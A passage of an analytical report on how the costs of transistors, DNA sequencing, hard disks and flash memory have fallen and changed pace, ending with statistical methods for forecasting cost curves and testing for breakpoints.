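Flamm's index probably understates the decline in prices because it gives each processor architecture (its basic design) a separate price level. If a new architecture offers more performance for the same price, the index attributes the gain to the architecture instead of counting it as a fall in price. A large b probably makes the other index overstate the decline. For 2007 to 2012, Byrne and colleagues estimate b at about 2.6, which means that a chip with twice the performance sold for about six times the price.

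A cruder calculation divides price by performance, which avoids having to estimate b. In Byrne and colleagues' data, the average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of slowing. Performance rose by about 41% a year until 2004 and 29% a year afterwards. The price per unit of performance fell by about 37% a year in the first period and 31% in the second. This suggests a real but modest slowdown, although that conclusion depends on how well the tests represent what people do with computers.

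Byrne and colleagues ask why computer prices fell so slowly if processors were still getting cheaper so fast, and they suspect that the official computer price index has errors too, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*. Their data end in 2013, before Intel's long delay, so they don't show whether the old pace continued through the delay.

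### Physics, money and competition

Physics best explains why processors stopped getting faster at the old rate. Leakage and heat affected every manufacturer, and Intel and other firms gave up on faster clocks at about the same time. Spending more on cooling gained only a little extra speed.

Rising costs better explain why many companies stayed with older processes. GlobalFoundries, which makes chips for other firms, abandoned its 7-nanometre process in August 2018 because most of its customers had no plans to use it. Demand for the 14-nanometre generation had been half that for 28 nanometres, and the company thought demand might halve again at 7 nanometres. Meanwhile, manufacturers were adding capacity for old 200-millimetre wafers, an expansion Flamm calls unprecedented. This is what the effort explanation predicts once the next generation works but is no longer profitable for most products.

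Only Samsung, Intel and TSMC were then still developing processes below 10 nanometres for processors and similar chips. Under strong competition, prices should eventually fall by as much as manufacturing costs do, but a dominant firm can keep some of the savings. Intel began a campaign to raise its profit margins around 2010, when its main rival, AMD, was weak. Slower price declines after that may partly reflect higher margins.

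Flamm's index also changes too abruptly for manufacturing technology to be the only cause. It fell by 10% a year from 2004 to 2006 and by 35% a year from 2006 to 2009, although Intel introduced new processes about every two years throughout. The faster decline began when Intel answered a challenge from AMD with a new family of processors. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warned in 2006 against treating changes in chip prices or costs as changes in the pace of technology, even over fairly long periods.

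Competition is a poorer explanation for the delay of Intel's 10-nanometre process. Intel had planned the process for 2017 but had trouble manufacturing chips with it. The delay helped Intel's rivals, so the company had good reason to avoid one.

### How belief might still have mattered

These slowdowns show that belief alone could not sustain the pace, but it may have kept firms on schedule longer than they would otherwise have stayed. Intel maintained its two-year cycle for a decade after clock speeds stalled, even though the cost of processing silicon rose 5 to 8% a year for most of that time. This resembles the version of the coordination game in which the fast pace still works but has a smaller payoff than before.

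Flamm credits shared planning with speeding up the industry for more than a decade. But he also gives a competitive reason for Intel's schedule. After Intel left the memory business in 1985, it fell as much as three years behind memory makers in adopting new processes. It moved to a two-year cycle to catch up, and did so in 1997.

Intel and other firms reportedly withdrew from the international roadmap around 2012, before Intel's cycle lengthened. If belief set the pace, the collapse of this shared forecast could have caused the slowdown. But chip designers were already complaining about costs in 2012, so firms may have left because they expected it. Gains in speed and energy efficiency had also slowed years earlier, while the roadmaps were still in full use.

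The belief may also have shifted toward whole systems, which ASML now expects to supply more of the progress, for example through stacking chips or combining several in one package. ASML forecasts that the smallest detail its machines can print will halve about every six years. That would fit four times as many transistors in the same area, which is a doubling every three years, so other improvements have to supply the rest of a two-year doubling.

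Stacking chips raises the number of components without necessarily making them cheaper. If a manufacturer makes two identical chips separately and stacks them, the package has twice as many transistors as one chip but uses twice as much processed silicon, and joining the chips adds to the cost.

In 2014 AMD set a system-level target of making its mobile processors 25 times as energy-efficient by 2020. It reached 31.7 times, a doubling about every 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the data and credited better design and a close focus on efficiency. The target may have kept AMD's engineers focused, but AMD chose it knowing its own plans, as Moore had when he made his forecasts.

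## Gene sequencing and data storage as comparison cases

In chips, research spending and the difficulty of shrinking transistors both rose gradually while belief in Moore's law persisted, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. Gene sequencing and data storage departed from their trends more sharply, and at other dates. Sequencing means reading the order of the bases in DNA, the four kinds of chemical unit that carry genetic information. A human genome has about three billion bases. In 2003 the physicist Rob Carlson plotted how quickly machines for reading and writing DNA were improving. People now call such plots Carlson curves, by analogy with Moore's law.

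### What the sequencing series counts

The best record of sequencing costs comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which has collected figures since 2001 from the sequencing centres it funds. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, staff originally used the centres' regular reports to decide which projects the institute could afford next, and expected costs to fall with experience.

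The centres reported the cost of a megabase, which is a million bases. NHGRI then calculated

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

where coverage is the average number of times a machine reads each base. In October 2005 a megabase cost $767 and the assumed coverage was 6, so a genome cost $13.8 million. Nobody sequenced a human genome for that amount. The centres were working on other species at the time, and the dog genome, which is about the same size, cost some $30 million over the whole project.

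NHGRI's cost figures include labour, chemicals, overhead, basic data processing and the price of instruments, spread over three years. They exclude quality control, project management, developing new methods, and all later analysis, such as interpreting a patient's genome. Until 2004 the centres reported broader costs, including technology and software development. The cost of a genome halved between October 2003 and April 2004, at about the time the definition narrowed, so some of that drop may be an accounting change.

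A worked example in *the cost of doing sequencing* (2010) suggests how much a narrow definition of sequencing cost can leave out. Producing one genome costs $14,710, made up of $12,500 for the sequencing run, $2,000 to acquire the sample, $200 to prepare the DNA and $10 for ethical approval. Technical staff, disk space and computing add about $1,850. A 50% overhead on everything would bring the total to about $24,800, nearly twice the cost of the run alone.

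### The cost at each turn

The costs in this table come from Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

| Period | Cost of a genome at the start | Cost at the end | Rate of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% a year |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% a year |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 16% a year |
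| April to July 2015 | $4,211 | $1,363 | 68% in one quarter |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 | $525 | 13% a year |

Whether sequencing beat Moore's law before 2008 depends on which version of the law we use. NHGRI's chart uses a line that halves every two years, a drift of −0.35. Sequencing costs had a drift of −0.43 in this period, so they fell faster than that line but more slowly than transistor costs, which had a drift of −0.50 in Farmer and Lafond's data.

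Over the whole series, the cost fell by an average of 44% a year, but it never stayed near that rate for long. A single straight line fitted to the logarithm of cost would roughly match the two endpoints but fit poorly almost everywhere in between.

The first break came in January 2008, when the centres changed their sequencing method. Until then they used a technique that Frederick Sanger developed in the 1970s. Technicians copy a DNA fragment so that the copies stop at every possible length, and a machine sorts the copies by length in a hair-thin tube and identifies the last base of each. Each tube reads one fragment of 500 to 600 bases per run. A common machine had 96 tubes, so it read about 53,000 bases per run, and covering a human genome six times took around 340,000 runs.

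Massively parallel sequencing machines fix millions of DNA fragments to a surface. A typical machine repeatedly adds a single base to every fragment and photographs the surface, so each photograph records one base from every fragment. Engineers can raise the output by packing the fragments closer together, so sequencing now benefits from miniaturization, as chips do.

The new machines read only 75 to 150 bases from each fragment, and short pieces are harder to put in order. The centres therefore needed a coverage of 30 instead of 6, and had to align the pieces to an already assembled human genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that "the $1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment." Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a megabase fell to 1/26 of its earlier level, but the cost of a genome fell only to about a fifth, because each genome now took five times as many megabases.

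Record-keeping made the break look more sudden than it was. The first parallel machines went on sale in about 2005, and the centres tested them before using them for routine work. NHGRI didn't count the cost of testing a new type of machine, so its cost series included the machines only once they worked well. The omission affects the date of the break more than its size, since the cost kept falling by about 80% a year for four years.

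### Did production drive the fall?

Wetterstrand and LoTempio also list the centres' cumulative output, so we can compare the curve with Wright's law. Cumulative output grew 35-fold from 2001 to 2007 and 41-fold from October 2011 to May 2022, and in both periods the cost fell 40% with each doubling. On this reading, sequencing got cheaper more slowly after 2011 only because output was doubling every two years instead of every fourteen months.

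Some of that agreement is probably luck. The series starts at 16,200 megabases and leaves out whatever the centres had produced earlier. If they had already produced another 30,000 megabases, the first figure would be about 50% per doubling. Wright's law with a constant exponent also doesn't fit the years from 2007 to 2011, when the cost of a megabase fell by 58% per doubling.

The centres' spending suggests that output grew mostly because sequencing had become cheaper, rather than the reverse. In the quarter to October 2007 they read about 30,000 megabases at $397 each, for a total of $12 million. In the quarter to October 2011 they read 105 million megabases at roughly 9 cents each, for a total of $9 million. They read about 3,450 times as much for less money. Sales to the rest of the world, which these figures don't cover, may still have lowered costs by paying for the machine makers'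 research.

### The $1,000 genome

Sequencing had its own published target. Scientists were already talking about a "$1,000 genome" in December 2001, and in February 2004 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which NHGRI is a part, asked for research proposals to achieve it. According to The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*, sequencing a mammalian-sized genome then cost $10 million to $50 million. The NIH aimed to cut this a hundredfold in five years, to about $100,000, and another hundredfold in the next five. Meeting either goal required costs to fall 60% a year.

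The field met the first goal on time, as NHGRI's figure fell below $100,000 between July and October 2009. The second stage should have been complete by October 2014, but a genome still cost $5,731 that month, and the figure didn't settle below $1,000 until February 2019. Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, had announced a $1,000 genome in January 2014, by its own accounting.

The cost of sequencing fell only fourfold from January 2004 to October 2007, then a hundredfold in the next two years and twelvefold in the five years after that. The target stayed the same throughout, so if people had followed it as a schedule, the cost should have fallen fairly steadily towards each deadline. The companies that built the first parallel machines, Solexa (1998) and 454 Life Sciences (2000), had also started before the programme.

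The programme's money is easier to connect with the results. Worth reports that the programmes run by Jeffery Schloss, who managed NHGRI's work on sequencing technology, awarded some $220 million and at some stage helped fund versions of nearly all the sequencing technologies now on sale. From 2004 to 2013 the programme supported 67 lead researchers, 35 of whom had never had an NIH research grant. Oxford Nanopore, which reads DNA by drawing it through a tiny hole, received no direct funding but licensed inventions from several grant holders. On the *Directors Page*, NHGRI's director credited the programme with "seminal contributions" to the fall in cost, though he was praising his own institute's work.

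The push for a $1,000 genome was more an effort than a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a researcher could accept a grant and improve a machine while doubting that anyone would reach that price. The target probably influenced what the NIH funded, much as Moore's law may have influenced chipmakers' budgets, but nobody could use it to schedule the discovery of a better method.

A cost target backed only by a prize achieved less. In 2006 the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million for sequencing 100 human genomes, and by 2011 the contest rules required a cost of $1,000 per genome and no more than one error per million bases. The foundation cancelled the contest in August 2013, two weeks before it was due to start. NHGRI's estimate that July was $5,550 per genome, for genomes of a much lower standard than the prize required.

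### One dominant supplier

Illumina bought Solexa in 2007, and its machines soon did most of the sequencing at the NHGRI centres. By the start of 2013 the institute had stopped collecting figures for the two rival types of machine. The fall in cost slowed in the same years. NHGRI's series records what the centres paid, so the cost of a genome includes Illumina's profit. A dominant supplier could have kept prices up while its own costs kept falling.

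We can put a rough limit on this effect. If the cost had kept falling at the 2001–07 rate after October 2011, a genome would have cost about $85 in May 2022. It cost $525, or 6.2 times as much. If Illumina's margin had risen from 30% to 70% of the price, its prices would have been 2.3 times as high for the same production cost. Even if payments to Illumina had made up the centres' whole cost, this extreme case would leave a factor of 2.7 unexplained. The centres also paid for labour and overhead, so the true effect was smaller.

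Applied Biosystems had also dominated the market for Sanger machines, but costs still fell 35% a year. So a single strong supplier doesn't always stop the decline.

The sudden drop in 2015 looks at least partly like a commercial decision. It came with Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of at least ten machines. Wetterstrand and LoTempio say the chemistry remained largely unchanged and the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. Illumina at first allowed customers to use the system only for whole human genomes, which protected the higher prices it charged for other work. A firm with strong competitors would have found such a restriction hard to enforce.

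### Prices quoted in 2026

Illumina's rivals are now advertising much lower prices. Complete Genomics (2026) quotes $100 per genome on a machine that lists for $800,000. On 20 October, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome at 30x coverage. That price would be a fall of 39% a year from NHGRI's figure of $525 in May 2022, which would look like a return to sequencing's old pace.

But these numbers measure different things. Ultima ties its $60 to a new set of consumables, the chemicals and wafers that a laboratory uses up in each run. In February the company had priced its largest machine at $1.25 million and put its capacity at 60,000 genomes a year. Spreading that price over three years, as NHGRI does in its accounts, adds $7 to each genome at full capacity and $69 at a tenth of capacity. If sample preparation, labour and overhead cost another $150, the total at full capacity is $217.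 The cost would then have fallen by 18% a year since 2022, not far from the slow rate of the previous decade.

Other companies' prices are for different products. PacBio (2026) lists $345 for a genome, or under $300 for large customers, but its machines read much longer pieces of DNA, which makes it easier to assemble a genome without a reference. Human Longevity (2026) sells sequencing to the public for $599, including a computer-generated interpretation. That is ten times Ultima's figure at the same coverage, which gives some idea of how much of the final price goes to things other than the sequencing run.

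Quoted prices fell as new competitors entered the market, which we would expect if Illumina had been keeping prices high. But the competitors also brought new machines, so better technology could explain the lower prices.

### Kryder's law

A hard disk stores each bit as a small magnetized patch on a spinning platter. Areal density is the number of bits per square inch of platter. The motor, platters and casing cost about the same however much data the drive holds, so a gigabyte gets cheaper as density rises. IBM's first disk drive, in 1956, stored about 2,000 bits per square inch. By 2005 the best drives stored about 100 billion, so density had doubled every 1.9 years on average. That year *Scientific American* called the trend Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate.

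Progress was fastest around 2000, when more sensitive reading heads briefly allowed storage density to double about every year. The cost of a byte fell by 30 to 40% a year for about thirty years, then by less than 20% a year from about 2010.

The main physical obstacle was heat. Each bit covers many magnetic grains, and the drive reads their combined signal. If engineers shrink the bit but not the grains, fewer grains fit inside it and the signal gets noisier. If they shrink the grains too, random thermal motion can flip a grain and destroy the data. On average a grain keeps its direction for about

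τ = τ₀ · e^(KV/k_BT)

where V is its volume, K measures how strongly the material resists flipping, k_BT is the thermal energy at temperature T, and τ₀ is about a billionth of a second. When the exponent is 60, a grain lasts for billions of years. If engineers halve the volume, the exponent drops to 30 and the grain lasts about three hours.

A material with twice the resistance would restore the exponent to 60, but writing to it would require a stronger magnetic field, and heads were already close to the strongest field they could produce. Heat-assisted magnetic recording avoids this problem by using a laser to warm a tiny spot so that the head can flip it. The spot becomes stable again as it cools.

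In 2008 Seagate's roadmap showed heat-assisted recording replacing the existing method in 2009. In the mid-2010s an industry roadmap still projected that disks would soon be improving by 30% a year again. Seagate didn't ship heat-assisted drives in large numbers until 2024. Chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors with older machines while they waited for extreme ultraviolet lithography, but disk makers had weaker substitutes. They overlapped the tracks and fitted more platters into each drive, and each extra platter adds cost as well as capacity.

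### Floods, mergers and falling sales

The fall in disk prices had begun to slow in 2010, the year before floods in Thailand destroyed 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity and prices jumped. The floods, in October 2011, were therefore not the only cause of the end of Kryder's law. If they had been, prices should have returned to the old trend once the factories reopened. In 2014, two and a half years after the floods, disk storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied.

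The size of that gap depends heavily on how fast we think prices were falling before. A 2014 projection put disk prices in 2020 at 130 to 300 times the old trend, if prices fell 20% or 10% a year after 2014. Since the gap was already sevenfold in 2014, those figures imply that prices had been falling about 50% a year. If the old trend was instead a fall of 40% a year, the same starting gap would have grown to 40 to 80 times by 2020, which is still a clear slowdown.

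Mergers came at about the same time. Seagate took over Samsung's disk business at the end of 2011, and Western Digital bought Hitachi's a few months later. These mergers reduced the number of manufacturers from five to three and probably weakened price competition. But they came after the slowdown began, and firms often merge because their market has stopped growing.

Disk sales peaked in 2010 at around 650 million drives and fell by more than half over the next decade, as laptops switched to flash memory and people bought phones and tablets instead of computers. If the effort explanation is right, that loss of sales should slow the fall in cost. But disks, unlike chips, reached the limit on grain size at almost the same time as they lost customers, and we can't tell from price data how much each contributed to the slowdown. The long delay to heat-assisted recording suggests that physics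 contributed more, since Seagate kept working on the method throughout and stood to gain a great deal from it.

The change affected archives most. If an archive stores a fixed amount of data forever and its storage costs fall by a fraction k each year, the total bill, ignoring interest, is the first year's cost divided by k. That is 2.5 times the first year's cost when k is 0.4, 3.3 times when it is 0.3, and ten times when it is 0.1. An archive that had planned on Kryder's law could have enough money for only a quarter of what it had promised.

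### A forecast for 2020

*After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009) compared hard disks with the technologies that might replace them by 2020. News reports differ on its figure for disks. The Register (2014) gives more than 40 terabytes on a two-platter 2.5-inch drive, while Neowin's *Magnetic-based HDDs still cheapest in 2020* gives more than 14 terabytes for about $40.

In 2020 a 2.5-inch drive with two platters held 2 terabytes, so the forecast capacity was too high by a factor of 7 or 20, depending on the report. The forecast price was also too low. Fourteen terabytes for $40 is less than $3 a terabyte, but in 2020 even large desktop drives cost roughly $20 a terabyte.

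The Register had already said in 2014 that the larger figure was unattainable. Platters then held about 500 gigabytes, and reaching that figure would have required 40 times as much within six years, an increase of 85% a year. Even the smaller figure required 55% a year. The trend was named after Kryder, who had led research at the industry's largest firm, so it should have lasted if expert confidence could keep a curve going.

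Kryder and Kim's comparison of storage technologies was more accurate than their numerical forecast. They correctly expected disks to remain cheaper per terabyte than flash in 2020. By early 2016, an executive at the flash manufacturer SanDisk was wrongly predicting that flash would be cheaper than disks "very soon". But Kryder and Kim also thought flash would reach its limits before 2020, and they saw two newer kinds of memory as the most likely challengers to disks. Neither became a cheap replacement for disks, and flash continued to improve.

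### Flash, DRAM and the shortage of 2025 and 2026

Flash memory chips store data in phones and solid-state drives. Their price per gigabyte fell by very roughly 50% a year in the 2000s and 25% a year in the 2010s. In 2002 Hwang Chang-gyu, who ran Samsung's memory business, predicted that flash density would double every year, which became known as Hwang's law. Samsung kept up that pace until about 2007. But Samsung could choose its own products to match the prediction, so its success is only weak evidence that the prediction drove the progress.

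As flash cells shrank, they held so few electrons that losing a handful could corrupt the data. Manufacturers began stacking cells vertically in 2013. Unlike stacking finished chips, this makes each cell cheaper, because manufacturers deposit dozens of layers and etch holes through all of them at once, so a single expensive step forms cells in every layer. Kryder and Kim's limit applied to flat cells, and manufacturers got past it by changing the design.

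From autumn 2025, prices rose as companies building AI data centres bought far more memory than manufacturers had planned for. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make nearly all the world's DRAM, moved production to the high-bandwidth memory used with AI processors, which needs about three times as much silicon per bit. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM more than doubled within months. Flash prices also rose, and both were still climbing in early 2026.

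A price rise like this could mean several things for the long-term curve. Suppose a gigabyte costs $100 and normally gets 25% cheaper each year, but a shortage doubles the price to $200 by the end of the first year. If new factories end the shortage and the price returns to its old path, a gigabyte will cost $42 at the end of the third year. If the usual decline resumes from the higher price, it will cost $113. If the decline has stopped, it will still cost $200. All three cases look the same at the end of the first year, and only the last is a breakpoint as this report uses the term.

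Production costs are a better early guide than prices. Memory chips did not become twice as expensive to make in late 2025, so most of the price increase went to the manufacturers' profits. High profits pay for new factories, which usually take two years or more to build. DRAM prices also more than doubled between 2016 and early 2018, then fell by more than half by the end of 2019. The present rise is therefore more likely to reflect a shortage than a lasting break in the trend, although with three suppliers and rapidly growing demand, the shortage could last for years.

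DRAM chips were already gaining capacity much more slowly by 2010, long before AI companies were large customers. When the shortage ends, prices could therefore fall quickly for a year or two and still settle into a slower decline than the old 36% a year. Similarly, the temporary jump in disk prices after the Thai floods partly hid a slowdown that was already under way.

### The four technologies compared

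For transistors, the earlier rate is Farmer and Lafond's long-run average, while the later one comes from Intel's own account of its costs. The size of that break is therefore less certain than that of the others.

| Technology | Date of break | Yearly fall before | Yearly fall after | Main cause | Shared target | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | Gradual, from the 2000s | 39% | 17% (Intel, 2002–14) | Costlier processing, space lost to wiring | Industry roadmap | Three at the leading edge |
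| Sequencing, first break | January 2008 | 35% | 82% | Massively parallel machines | $1,000 genome | One, then three rivals |
| Sequencing, second break | Late 2011 | 82% | 22% | New method matured, one firm dominated | $1,000 genome | One |
| Hard disks | About 2010 | 30–40% | Under 20% | Limit on grain size, falling sales | Kryder's law, industry roadmaps | Five, then three |
| Flash | About 2010 | Roughly 50% | Roughly 25% | Flat cells became too small | Hwang's law, industry roadmap | Five or six |

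Every technology in the table had a shared target, and each slowed down while its target was still in place. Sequencing also sped up under a target, but with a method that other people had started to develop earlier. So these cases give little support to the idea that belief determines how fast a technology improves, though a target can attract money, as the $1,000 genome did.

Sequencing and flash support the effort explanation, but with research mattering more than accumulated production, since the important gain in both came from a new design rather than from making more of the old one. Disks best fit the modest version of the information-technology view, in which costs fall quickly as long as the device can shrink. They fit Kurzweil's strong version poorly, because the successor to ordinary magnetic recording arrived fifteen years later than Seagate had planned, and costs did not keep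 to their earlier trend in the meantime.

These technologies all depend on chips, so their similar rates of improvement amount to little more than one piece of evidence. In the sequencing example from 2010, disk space and computing made up $1,100 of about $16,560 before overhead, or 7%, so cheaper chips could have directly reduced the total only slightly. Their indirect effect was much larger, because nobody could photograph and sort millions of short DNA fragments without cheap image sensors and processors. Disk drives also need chips to decode faint signals.

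Dependence on chips can't explain the breaks as easily. Sequencing costs fell 82% a year while transistors were improving at less than half that rate, and disks slowed down while Intel was still releasing new chips every two years. Flash isn't independent of chips in this way, because a flash cell is a modified transistor made with much the same equipment.

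## How far a fitted cost curve can be trusted

Anyone who extended the earlier line for chips, sequencing or storage would have forecast costs wrongly after each break. People are tempted to extend these lines because they usually fit the past data so well. The common measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in log cost that a straight line accounts for. It is close to 1 for almost any technology whose cost has fallen a long way, because the overall fall is much larger than the deviations from the line.

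A straight line can fit past costs closely and still be a poor basis for a forecast. Suppose, in a simplified version of the DNA sequencing record, that the cost falls 35% a year for six years, 82% a year for the next four and 16% a year for two more. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the cost has an R² of 0.93, although the pace changed twice. Halfway through, the line is at less than a fifth of the actual cost. At the end, where a forecast would start, the line is falling five times as fast as the actual cost on a logarithmic scale.

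In this example, the cost also stays above the line for years and then below it. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which measures this persistence in the errors, is about 2 when each year's error is unrelated to the last and near 0 when errors persist. If it is lower than R², two series may appear closely related only because both have a trend. Lafond and colleagues fitted log cost to log cumulative production and found a Durbin-Watson statistic below R² for about half of their products.

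### Temporary and lasting shocks

A fixed trend treats the line as real and each year's departure from it as temporary:

y(t) = a + μt + e(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, a is a constant, μ is the drift and e(t) is that year's error. A random walk with drift starts instead from last year's cost:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where n(t) is a new shock whose standard deviation is the volatility K. Nothing pulls the cost back to an old line, so shocks accumulate.

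In the earlier example of a memory shortage, the price would return to its old path under the fixed trend. Under the random walk, the usual decline would resume from the higher price.

Nagy and colleagues used fixed trends, and their solar power forecast shows how these differ from a random walk. Solar costs had risen in the years before the forecast, partly because materials had become more expensive. The trend line lay well below the latest cost, so the forecast showed a sharp fall in the first year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead. Most of their data series were too short for standard tests to show directly which model was right. Real shocks are probably a mix of temporary and permanent, since a shortage ends but a cancelled research programme may never be made up.

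### How the error grows

To forecast with the random walk, we estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and extend it for τ years from the latest cost. The average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, because the changes in between cancel out. If μ̂ is the estimate, the forecast error is

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The τ future shocks are independent, each with variance K², so together they contribute K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes and has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in it by τ, which contributes K²τ²/m. The total is

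error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The K²τ part comes from future shocks, which nobody can know, so it would remain even with an infinitely long record. The K²τ²/m part comes from not knowing the true drift. It is small at first but grows with the square of the horizon τ, and it equals the K²τ part when we forecast as many years ahead as we have past changes, m.

The formula assumes that one year's shock has no bearing on the next. In the data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another, so Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over:

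y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

With their preferred θ of 0.63, a shock of 0.10 this year adds another 0.063 next year. When the forecast horizon and the data record are both long, this carryover multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9, which widens the range of likely outcomes by about 38% on a logarithmic scale.

The value of θ is somewhat uncertain. Averaging the estimates for separate technologies gives only about 0.25, but Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it makes the model's errors as large as those they observed. The higher value may therefore also be compensating for other problems, such as changes in the drift.

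### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the method with hindcasts. For each of 53 technologies, they took five consecutive yearly changes, estimated the drift and volatility, and forecast every later year for which they had data. Then they moved the window forward a year and repeated this. They made 8,212 forecasts and used the 6,391 with horizons of 20 years or less.

Many of these forecasts overlap, so they aren't 6,391 independent tests. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated datasets of the same size, made the same forecasts from them and compared the errors with the real ones. The real errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as the formula predicts. With θ at 0, the predicted squared errors were about half as large as the real ones, but with θ at 0.63 both their size and their spread matched. Beyond eleven years, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast,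 though few records were long enough to test this.

Technologies with long records also count for more in the test. A series allows forecasts from its sixth year onwards, so the 79 years of milk data supply 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the total. Disks supply 105 and sequencing 28. Farmer and Lafond report that the results did not change qualitatively when they weighted each technology equally or when they dropped half the technologies at random. The result is therefore fairly reliable for the group as a whole, but only weak evidence about any one fast-improving technology.

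With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, τ²/m is 80 and τ is 20, so four-fifths of the predicted error variance comes from uncertainty about the drift. A longer record should make forecasts much more accurate. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, to forecast the price of solar panels. Their median forecast for 2030 was less than a fifth of the 2013 price, but they still estimated about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

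The same method can estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. If solar panels start at three times the cost of a rival whose cost has no trend, they have an even chance of being cheaper after ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 years. More volatility in the rival's cost doesn't change that date, but it makes both an earlier and a later crossing more likely.

### Three forecasts for ten years ahead

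We can now forecast the three technologies whose later history appears in the previous sections. The median fall over ten years is e^(−10μ), and the simple 95% range multiplies and divides it by

e^(1.96 · K · √(10 + 100/m))

We calculated the forecasts in the table from Farmer and Lafond's estimates. The last column uses their full formula with θ = 0.63.

| Technology | Drift (μ) | Volatility (K) | Past changes (m) | Median fall | Simple 95% range | Range with correlated shocks |
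|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 148-fold | 28 to 790 | 16 to 1,400 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 19 | 330-fold | 29 to 3,800 | 12 to 8,800 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 12 | 4,400-fold | 4 to 4.7 million | 2.4-fold rise to 48-million-fold fall |

For disks, K² is 0.1024 and 10 + 100/19 is 15.26. Their product, 1.56, is the error variance, so the standard deviation is 1.25. The range therefore extends a factor of e^(1.96 × 1.25), or about 11.6, above and below the median.

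The ordinary formula for a fixed trend would give a much narrower range. If we fit a line to a typical 20-year random walk with the drift and volatility of disk costs, the line has an R² of about 0.99, and the cost stays within about 40% of it in most years. Treating these departures from the line as temporary gives a range of only about 125 to 870 for the same median.

Even the simple range for the random walk is a little too narrow, because K is an estimate. With only 12 past changes, the multiplier should be 2.20 instead of 1.96. That alone would widen the simple sequencing range to between 2-fold and 11-million-fold.

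### What happened over the next ten years

Farmer and Lafond's table lists 20 years of disk prices without dates, so several starting years are worth trying. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* gives the prices one large buyer paid for disks. The company paid just over 11 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and just under 3 cents in 2017. It later paid 1.4 cents per gigabyte for 16-terabyte drives, still only an eightfold fall from 2009. A forecast made in 2009 would therefore have predicted too large a fall, since even its wider range starts at 12-fold.

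The forecast does better with an earlier start, because the ten years then include some of the old pace. Working backwards from 2009 at the drift in the table gives a price of about 35 cents a gigabyte in 2007, and so a fall of about 12-fold by 2017. Mearian (2017), in *CW@50*, gives a lower 2017 price of 2 cents, which makes the fall about 18-fold. Both falls are outside the simple range and at or just inside the edge of the wider one. The same method gives a 27-fold fall from 2005 to 2015, close to the bottom of the simple range.

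These prices aren't adjusted for inflation, whereas the disk series is in 2005 dollars, according to Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies*. Adjusting them would add roughly a fifth to each fall. That would bring the forecast from 2005 just inside the simple range, but the later ones would still be outside it.

The sequencing series ends in October 2013. NHGRI put the cost of a genome at $5,550 that July. From there, the median forecast for ten years later was $1.25, and the 95% range ran from $1,300 down to about a tenth of a cent. By May 2022, NHGRI put the cost at $525, an 11-fold fall in just under nine years. If it kept falling at 13% a year, it was about $430 in October 2023. This is inside the forecast range, but the range was too wide to be much use.

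The transistor forecast is harder to check, because Intel's figures cover only its own manufacturing costs, while Farmer and Lafond's series is broader. Intel reports that its cost per transistor fell only ninefold in the twelve years to 2014. If costs across the industry fell at a similar rate, the ten-year forecast was wrong here too, even though transistors had the longest record and the lowest volatility of the three.

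The disk and sequencing forecasts came out differently largely because of when each technology changed pace. Sequencing had already sped up and slowed down before October 2013, and the model treated those changes as volatility. In the simplified record at the start of this section, the changes of pace alone produce a volatility of 0.67, compared with the measured 0.83. For disks, the record before the slowdown contained no change of that size, so K was too small. The formula allows for the kinds of changes in pace that a technology has already had, but makes little allowance for a first one.

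### Testing for a breakpoint

A forecaster might hope to do better by finding breakpoints and using only the data since the last one. A break test checks whether two slopes fit the data better than one by more than chance would explain. In the standard version for a fixed trend, the Chow test, we fit one line to all n points and then separate lines before and after the suspected date. If S₁ is the sum of squared errors from the single line and S₂ the sum from the two lines together, the test statistic is

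F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)]

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so S₂ can't be larger than S₁. The 2 in the formula for F is the number of extra parameters, a second slope and a second starting level. A large F means these parameters improved the fit more than two arbitrary ones usually would.

The Chow test assumes that errors in different years are unrelated. A random walk wanders away from any fixed line for years at a time, so it can produce a large F even if its drift never changed. For cost curves it is safer to compare the average yearly changes before and after the date:

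z = (μ₂ − μ₁) / (K · √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂))

The disk series has 19 changes, with an average of −0.58. Backblaze's prices imply an average of −0.16 over the eight years after 2009. With K at 0.32, z is 3.1, well above the usual threshold of 1.96, which a series with no break exceeds only 5% of the time. The calculation is rough because the two averages come from different sets of prices.

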